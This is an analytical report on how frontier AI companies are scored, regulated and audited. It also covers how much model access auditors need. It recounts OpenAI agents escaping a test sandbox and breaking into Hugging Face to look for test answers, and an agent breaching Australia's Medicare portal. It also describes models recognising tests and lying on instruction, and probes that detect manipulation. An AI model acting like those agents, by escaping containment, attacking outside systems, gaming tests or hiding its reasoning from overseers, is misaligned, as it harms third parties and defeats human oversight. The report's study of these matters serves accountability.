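A company can sometimes raise its score with little work. The Future of Life Institute advises each company on how to improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of this advice would change how a company operates. For example, the institute recommends that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override the company's safety advisory group. But a company could satisfy other suggestions, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, with a document that nobody follows.

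The 37 indicators include whether a company returned the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company can therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the statement, even if it tests its models carefully.

Both scorecards also depend on companies telling the truth. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are accurate. Nvidia withdrew its statement about its internal controls even though an auditor had approved it, which is a reason to worry about that assumption.

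Scores also depend on how each index weights its criteria. On the transparency index, publishing a log of changes to a model counts as much as publishing what the model cost to build. On the safety index, the six domains count equally, and no company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Without that domain, Anthropic's C+ would become a B- and OpenAI's C would become a C+. Anthropic would still come first, since it leads in five of the six domains, so the ranking is more reliable than the letter grades.

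The transparency researchers publish how often their scorers agreed, but the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers disagreed widely. Axios notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. A panel with other views might have graded the companies' plans quite differently.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies whose customers can download a model and add their own safety controls. It also argued that letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. Mistral has a point, because outsiders can test an open-weight model without asking permission. But they learn little from open weights about how a company makes decisions, and Mistral has not published a safety framework. Its score of 18 in the transparency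 index was for its flagship model, Medium 3, which had closed weights.

### Which claims about power do the indicators cover?

No single indicator in either scorecard could confirm or refute the market claim or the capability claim. Some indicators match the other three claims more closely, but important evidence is missing for each claim.

| Claim | Closest indicators in the transparency index | Closest indicators in the AI Safety Index | What neither measures |
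|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Computing provider; cost of the model; amount of use; largest business customers | None | Revenue, market shares and exclusive contracts |
| Control | Organisation chart; a body that reviews models before release | Company structure and mandate | Voting rights, and who can dismiss the chief executive |
| Rules | Commitments made to governments | Policy engagement on AI safety regulations | Lobbying money, and whether the company got what it asked for |
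| Capability | How the company divides computing power among its teams; stages of release | Monitoring of models during internal use | The gap between the best internal model and the best public one |
| Accountability | Coordination with governments after release; reporting of security incidents | Reporting of serious incidents to governments; independent review of safety tests | Which bodies can demand answers or impose penalties |

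The safety index did turn up one useful fact about the capability claim. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing related to its staff's own use of a model, and it said that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Many employees were therefore using a model before outsiders had finished testing it, but the index doesn't include how long that period lasted or how far the model was ahead of anything on sale. An account of how companies divide their computing power would help show what they do with their strongest models. DeepSeek published one, but none of the five American frontier companies did.

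On the policy indicator, reviewers credited Anthropic with generally positive engagement and criticised OpenAI's shifting positions on state laws. They were judging each company's attitude to safety laws, which is a poor guide to how much it influences those laws.

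## What must AI companies disclose by law?

Scorecards can assess only what companies choose to publish, and a company can stop publishing at any time. Some disclosure is now required by law. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and California's law since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois start to apply in January 2027. Legislators wrote these laws mainly to prevent accidents and misuse, so the required disclosures provide information about companies' power mostly as a by-product.

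### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. SB 53 does not create a register of these companies, so outsiders have to infer who they are.

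A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about such a model, whether it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of its own staff using its models. A catastrophe is a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaped control.

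California sets no minimum standard for any of this. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. But a company must follow its published framework, and it may not make materially false statements about doing so. It can weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The four companies that the Future of Life Institute criticised for weakening their pledges to pause could therefore legally do so.

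When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. These duties begin when the developer makes the model available to a third party, so it does not have to publish a report on a model that only its employees use, however capable the model is.

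California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that they set themselves. The office's web page for these reports, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a confidential portal. SB 53 exempts the summaries from public records requests and limits access to officials with a specific need to know. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual report on safety incidents, but it doesn't have to publish anything about internal use.

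Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties, and far less for the leading developers.

Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without following its own framework. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, found this especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but did not comment on the case. The Midas Project also argued that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This points to a weakness in SB 53, since a vague framework is harder to violate than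 a precise one.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires the same frameworks and reports as California's law and defines catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists two differences. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York is also creating an office that can write rules, within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. California's agencies can mostly only recommend that the legislature make changes.

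New York's law also differs in requiring ownership information, which bears directly on the claim that a few people control AI companies. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that a large developer must file a statement with the department before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and that the statement must include information about the developer's ownership if it is privately held. OpenAI is the most obvious company this would cover. The ownership requirement would stop applying to Anthropic once its shares are listed, though its securities filing already contains more than New York is likely to request. A list of owners would also not have shown the extra votes held by Anthropic's founders.

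Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to Dougherty (2026) of Capitol News Illinois. It is the first American law to require an annual outside audit of large frontier developers. The auditor must be independent and have no financial conflicts, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The company must give the auditor unredacted versions of whatever it publishes under the law, along with any other material reasonably necessary for the audit, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

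These audits will not begin until January 2028. Auditors will check only whether a company has substantially complied with its safety duties, so they could find it fully compliant even if one person controlled it and it rented all its chips from a rival.

Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have in effect created a national standard, since developers operate the same models everywhere. That seems right for published documents, because people in any state can read a framework on a company's website. It's less true of confidential reports, which go only to the states that require them.

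### The EU's AI Act

The EU's law applies more widely and gives regulators much stronger powers to investigate. It covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Each developer must publish a summary of its training content and have a copyright policy. It must also keep technical documentation, including the computing power and energy used in training, and give it to regulators on request. Makers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

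Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires signatories to send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model, and it sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

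Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and if they are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access that may include source code. It can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can fine a company, including for refusing access, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

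The AI Office is therefore the only regulator in this group with a specific power to inspect a frontier model. However, the Act's preamble exempts a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if the model is not essential to a product or service and does not affect people's rights. The strongest unreleased models may qualify for this exemption.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
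|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| What the public gets | Safety framework; report on each released model | The same | The same, plus an annual audit summary and redacted audit report | Summary of training content |
| What officials get | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Incident reports; ownership of private developers | Incident reports; redacted audit report | Technical documents on request; incident reports; model reports under the code |
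| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

### The voluntary federal arrangements

Congress has passed no equivalent law, and the Trump administration has relied on agreements with the companies. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government access to their most capable models 30 days before release. The order rules out any licensing or approval requirement, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Agencies were to devise a classified test to determine which models qualify, and the National Security Agency would apply it.

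An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days. Trump postponed signing it after the industry complained of overregulation, and the final order cut the period to 30 days. *Trump signs AI order after delay* (Semafor, 2026) quotes Politico calling this "the AI industry's latest victory". The change is better evidence that companies shape their own rules than any spending total, because researchers can compare the draft with the final order and know that the industry objected in between. They would still need to know which companies objected and whether officials had their own reasons for the cut.

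The framework for carrying out the order was confidential. On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, wrote to Trump asking him to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security, but they wanted the standards and operating details to be public. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and "enable regulatory capture". They also pointed out that early access gives the government power to deny or restrict the public's access. Hadshar's worry about oversight applies here, because officials gain power over the companies and outsiders cannot check how they use it.

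On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the agreement that he called "morally binding". The six were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies committed themselves to four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

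- internal controls that monitor what models can do and keep them from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

None of these layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also sets no common auditor or testing method. The Accord leaves companies to develop standards together. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the Accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

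In Bovens's terms, the company's own board is the body that would call managers to account. At Meta and at xAI's parent, SpaceX, board members owe their seats to Zuckerberg and Musk, respectively. A committee of such members could still help catch engineering mistakes.

The Accord may already have had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors and linked them to its commitments at the White House. But California had just sued OpenAI, and the company had spent months explaining a break-in by its own agents, so it's hard to credit the Accord alone.

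### Testing the reporting rules on two break-ins

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off and almost no connection to the outside world. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service that linked them to outside software, then attacked Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

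OpenAI did not have to report this under SB 53. A state official, Jonathan Snow, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- access to or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophe that has actually happened;
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury;
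- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the law's deception provision could apply. The exception for evaluations covers only deception, and only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describe it more broadly, as leaving out what models do during evaluations. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exception did not cover it. The state would still have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that this made a catastrophe materially more likely. The harm thresholds therefore explain more of the gap in the law than the exception does.

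A legal definition of reportable incidents could include any unauthorised access to a third party's systems and leave out everything that stays inside the test environment. There is a reasonable case for leaving out behaviour in tests, because companies deliberately provoke bad behaviour there. If they had to report every instance, officials would receive many trivial reports and companies might test less. This argument doesn't apply once a model attacks someone outside the test.

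Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that the law was still strong. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that by September he considered it a mistake that the law did not cover the attack. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This was a change of position, since OpenAI had opposed an earlier and stricter California bill in 2024. However, the sentence Engadget quotes would require companies to watch for such incidents and does not mention telling anyone about them.

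SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't monitor its agents closely may never have to report one. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test.

The second break-in went unreported for longer. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A breach with minor effects would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California either.

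A wider definition alone would not have helped Australia. Under SB 53, incident reports go to California's emergency office. Officials there may pass them on to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but the text has no provision for warning a foreign government or the organisation the model attacked. New York's 72-hour reports likewise go to the state. Australia needed a rule more like the data-breach laws that make a hacked company notify its customers, except that the duty would fall on the company whose model did the hacking.

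The EU's rules might have just barely covered the Hugging Face attack. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that only harm to property or the environment could plausibly apply, because legislators wrote the definition for AI products and never adapted it for models. The code of practice goes further by setting a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But both break-ins happened before August, while the AI Office still could not fine anyone.

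Other companies had similar incidents. By the end of September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases of Claude models entering outside systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed one incident of its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the summer's incidents triggered SB 53. Companies that disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, or may have had some and not disclosed them. Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, argue that the Hugging Face attack shows that stronger rules on sharing such information are needed.

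### The case that California did bring

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, but the claims rest on older, more general law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes the grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), and the total will depend on how a court counts violations. He also wants an order that would make OpenAI change how it tests models and give up profits from the practices at issue, which is probably the bigger threat to the company.

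Bonta's office described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the office had opened an investigation and served a subpoena in September, but OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the complaint, which attributes the uncertainty about the extent of OpenAI's violations to the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, had engaged with Bonta's office, and was being singled out for a problem that every major developer has found.

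Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can publish a lot and still leave a prosecutor's questions unanswered. The attorney general of the state with the country's first frontier AI law needed a subpoena and a lawsuit to find out what had happened. Other states had even less to work with, and after the attack 15 of them joined a public demand that OpenAI provide information, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

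### What the laws leave out about power

One sentence in SB 53's opening statement of the legislature's reasons mentions that transparency can help competition, but none of the law's disclosure duties are based on that point. Whether the law covers a developer depends on its revenue and computing power, but the developer doesn't have to publish either figure. The only part of SB 53 that deals with who owns computing power is a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which takes effect only if the state funds it. The EU can request figures on the computing power behind a particular model, but it doesn't routinely collect the data on chip holdings and exclusive cloud contracts needed to test the market claim.

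New York's ownership statement is the only direct requirement in the state laws to disclose who controls an AI company. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that some critics preferred to Anthropic's draft, would create a public federal register of large developers and require them to disclose their ultimate owners, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. None of the laws in force covers lobbying or requires a company to publish the drafts and requests it sends to officials, so disclosures under these laws don't help test the claim that companies write their own rules.

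The required disclosures are most relevant to the capability claim, that companies can use AI that nobody else has. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they review safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", and the confidential summaries give the state some information about the results. But these summaries of catastrophic risk need not include how far the internal model is ahead of the public one, which employees may use it, or what they do with it.

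SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk widens this gap. It covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user, but a model that faithfully helps a chief executive outmanoeuvre rivals, regulators or the company's own board has not evaded anyone's control. However much power the executive gained, SB 53 would not count the result as a catastrophe unless the model also helped with a weapon or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime by itself. The law also excludes losses in the value of equity, so damage to a competitor's share price would not count.

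California can penalise false statements about catastrophic risk, and the AI Office can inspect models and impose large fines, so the general claim that nobody can make the companies answer is too strong. But neither power covers how a company's leaders use its strongest models for ordinary commercial or political advantage. California's case against OpenAI will be an early test of whether a state can get full answers even about safety, where these laws are strongest.

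## How does an audit of an AI company work, and how much access does it need?

An audit could answer some of the questions that the disclosure laws leave open. The White House Accord commits six companies to outside auditors but does not explain how an audit should work. The most detailed proposal comes from Brundage and 47 colleagues, who in January 2026 set out the steps of an audit and four levels of thoroughness. They wrote it for safety and security, but the same steps could test a claim about power, such as a company's claim that no executive can use its internal models outside its written rules and that it logs every use.

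### The steps of an audit

The audit starts with a contract that fixes its scope. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that auditors try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo is checking at OpenAI, including that models have not covertly tried to work against the company during internal use. The claim about executives would need to be similarly precise. The contract would have to name the models it covers and settle whether an assistant who types an executive's questions counts as the executive. It should also let the auditor widen the scope if they find something unexpected.

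The auditor then needs a standard to judge the company against. Financial auditors have accounting rules, but nobody has agreed on detailed criteria for frontier AI, so an auditor has to combine laws, industry practice and the company's own policies. If the auditor used only the company's policies, a company that lets its chief executive use any model for any purpose, as long as the system logs it, would pass.

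Next the auditor collects evidence, such as policies, access logs, records of computing use, notes of decisions, and interviews with staff. If a company withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count that against the company, as financial auditors do.

The auditor also runs tests, such as trying to open an internal model from an executive's account without the required approval and checking whether the system blocks and logs the attempt. Auditors should choose their own methods and, where possible, write down their questions and pass marks before seeing any results, so that they can't fit the criteria to the findings. They should also confirm that the model they are testing is the one the company uses.

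The company then sees a draft. It can correct factual errors and supply context that the auditor missed, and its objections go into the final record. An arbitrator settles any remaining disputes. For the claim about executives, the managers who would normally answer the draft are the people whose conduct it describes, so independent directors should probably see it first.

Finally, the full report goes to the board, the relevant executives and sometimes a regulator. The public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. Readers also need to know how the audit was done, because a finding of "no violations" means little if the auditor saw only three days of logs. *Audit Cards* (2025), which surveyed 28 earlier works on AI evaluations, lists six kinds of context that readers need: who the auditor is, what the audit covered, the methods, the access and resources, the safeguards on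 the process, and how the work was reviewed.

### Why audit the company and not just its models

Outside testers have usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. Brundage and colleagues argue that a correct finding about one model can still mislead people about the company, and they describe four ways this happens:

- The auditor tests the flagship product while a riskier model runs elsewhere. Developers keep many versions at once, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.
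- The company changes the system after the test, for example by relaxing a filter or giving the model a new tool.
- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help with them as part of an agent that carries out a long chain of steps.
- The company protects its public product well but leaves the servers that store the model's weights exposed. A thief could then run the model without any of the company's safeguards.

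Auditors would examine an AI company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware and how the company allocates it, and how people in the company make decisions.

The Hugging Face break-in supports this approach. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo stood to benefit from this argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company for a period. But the timing supports the argument, because the attack happened during OpenAI's own testing.

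### The four AI Assurance Levels

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how much the auditor has to accept without checking, which depends largely on the auditor's access to the models. An auditor with black-box access can send a model queries and read its output. Grey-box access also lets the auditor see some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access lets the auditor see all of them.

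| Level | Access | Duration | What the auditor still takes on trust | What the audit can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Black-box queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company tells the auditor about itself | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents |
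| AAL-2 (moderate) | Grey-box access; samples of logs; records of computing use and decisions; interviews across departments | Months at least | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, and policies that staff ignore in the areas examined |
| AAL-3 (high) | White-box access to every model; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large secret training runs |
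| AAL-4 (very high) | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Continuous | That nobody has a completely new way to defeat the checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden jobs |

A higher AI Assurance Level (AAL) lets an auditor make a stronger statement. After an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. After an AAL-2 audit, the auditor could report reproducing the company's own tests and confirming that the company followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, the auditor could rule out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. AAL-4 borrows from arms-control treaty verification, and its conclusions should hold even if a well-resourced company is determined to cheat.

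The independence rules also get stricter at higher levels. An AAL-1 auditor only has to disclose conflicts of interest, but from AAL-3 up, someone other than the company must pay for the audit.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best. For the leading developers, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal. This group might include any developer that in the past year has made a model no more than three months behind the state of the art. They focus on closed models because open weights pose different problems for auditors. They leave open who should be audited at the top two levels.

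The researchers estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year above that, though they call these figures very uncertain. These sums are small for companies that spend billions on computing, so cost alone would be a poor reason to refuse an audit. The more basic problem with the top two levels is that the methods are not ready. In January the researchers thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

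### What access is worth, measured

The levels are based on the assumption that deeper access improves audits, but they do not show how much each addition helps. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this in November 2026. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied how deeply each probe could access a model, how many queries it could use, and its size, which stood in for the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

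**Fairness.** The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lending model approves 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of another, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, with a wide range of gaps. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. Seeing further inside the classifier reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

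The gap is a property of the model's answers, so the auditor mostly needs enough answers to measure it. In the lending example, 50 applications from each group give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.10, which is two thirds of the gap. With 5,000 from each group, the standard error falls to about 0.01.

The second task, run on 1,500 small classifiers, was to detect when a developer manipulated its answers to an auditor. The developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the answer while still looking plausible. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

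Probes that saw only the final yes-or-no answer scored about 0.50, no matter how many queries or how much computing they had. Seeing the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average. Of the classifier's hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of its calculation, the one nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the one nearest the input 0.05. Together, these gains raised the average to only about 0.7. Access beyond the final answer was therefore necessary for catching the cheat, but it didn't make detection reliable. Probes with this access did better with more queries, although the benefit levelled off at about 100 queries per classifier.

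**Lies.** The third task used four real language models, Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probes had to spot replies in which a model, on instruction, gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. These are the average scores, with the top left figure worked out from the reported gain:

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
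|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Using thirty times as many transcripts improved results almost as much as access to one hidden layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. On average, extra transcripts could not fully make up for the missing layers, though on Mistral they could.

Given these results, a company that won't give a fairness auditor access to its model's internals can offer more queries instead, and the audit may lose very little. More queries don't help an auditor who sees only final answers and suspects the company of faking them. In an earlier auditing game that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team with only query access did not.

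Another argument for examining a model's internals is that models sometimes recognise a test. Apollo Research (2026) lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that speculated in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. It expects more capable models to hide this better, in which case an auditor who reads only what they write could miss it.

### What the simulations leave out

The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on new ones. In one setting, where a model chose a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions, the Llama and Mistral probes were no better than guessing. Extra transcripts usually slightly lowered the scores on new lies, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to lies told on instruction. A real auditor won't know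 beforehand what kind of lie to look for, so 0.67 is probably the more useful number.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make the results of AI evaluations informative "outside of the specific settings" of the test.

The researchers also had advantages that auditors lack, including every level of access and the correct answers to train on. The classifiers had only five inputs each. The paper's charts show the best of 64 runs, which makes the results look better than a typical run would. A cleverer method might still do better with the same resources. Most importantly for claims about power, the simulated auditors had no documents, access logs or interviews. The researchers suggest adding documentation and logs to later experiments.

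### What companies fear, and what auditors offer

Companies reasonably worry that deep access will expose their trade secrets, their users' private data and their models. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people with only ordinary query access could work out features of a model, extract its training data or train another model to imitate it. Embedded evaluators would see much more. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI fear these evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals.

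The general reply to concerns about confidentiality is that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the hackers they hire to test their security. Before a merger, for example, a "clean team" may study confidential data in a closed environment while staying out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict.

Apollo Research (2023) offered to work in guarded data rooms on a developer's premises, on machines cut off from outside networks, and to give a developer some of its tests to run under oversight. Handing over tests protects the model better, but the developer sees the questions and could train on them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits in which auditors cannot leak the model and the company cannot watch or influence the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that does this inside secure hardware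 on Nvidia chips, but only with small systems that are not in commercial use.

Tiered access also limits the risk, because an AAL-1 auditor never needs a model's weights. For private data, an auditor could work on company devices or read AI-written summaries that leave out sensitive details. Those summaries would need checking, especially if the company's own model wrote them.

Auditors can also restrict their own staff's access to information. The evaluator METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels and gives each unreleased model an animal codename. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's outputs. METR also warns staff not to confirm that they lack access to a model, because that reveals information by elimination. It has a SOC 2 Type I security certification, which covers the design of its controls at one point in time but not how well they work over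 time.

Some protections under discussion could damage the audit. Reuters reports that they include having company employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Staff may speak less frankly about the chief executive with a colleague in the room. Barring evaluators from working at two developers at once could leave a small evaluator dependent on one client, which Brundage and colleagues warn against. In other industries, auditors' independence typically comes into question when one client provides 10 or 15 percent of their fees.

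Secure rooms and codenames also can't determine what the public may read. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property.

### Testing the claim about executives at each level

At AAL-1, the auditor would get the written rules, an organisation chart and a signed statement that executives follow the rules, and could interview a few key employees. This evidence might show that the rules exempt the founders, but it would not show whether anyone follows them. Tests of the model would show how much an executive could do with it, but not who had used it.

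At AAL-2, the auditor could sample the access logs, compare them with approvals and computing records, and interview security staff. A sample can easily miss rare violations. Suppose an executive broke the rules on 5 of the year's 250 working days. If the auditor checks 30 days at random, the chance of including at least one of those five is about 48 percent. Checking every day would solve that problem, but not if an administrator had switched off logging for the executive's account. AAL-2 assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor, but executives are the people best placed to arrange a deception.

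At AAL-3, the auditor would monitor the logs continuously and could compare them with an account of everything the company's chips had done. Unlogged use would appear as unexplained chip time. The accounting would have to be extremely precise. If a company had 100,000 chips for internal work and could explain 99.5 percent of their time, the remainder would equal 500 chips running nonstop. A few executives' private AI agents might go unnoticed in that remainder, although a large secret training run would stand out.

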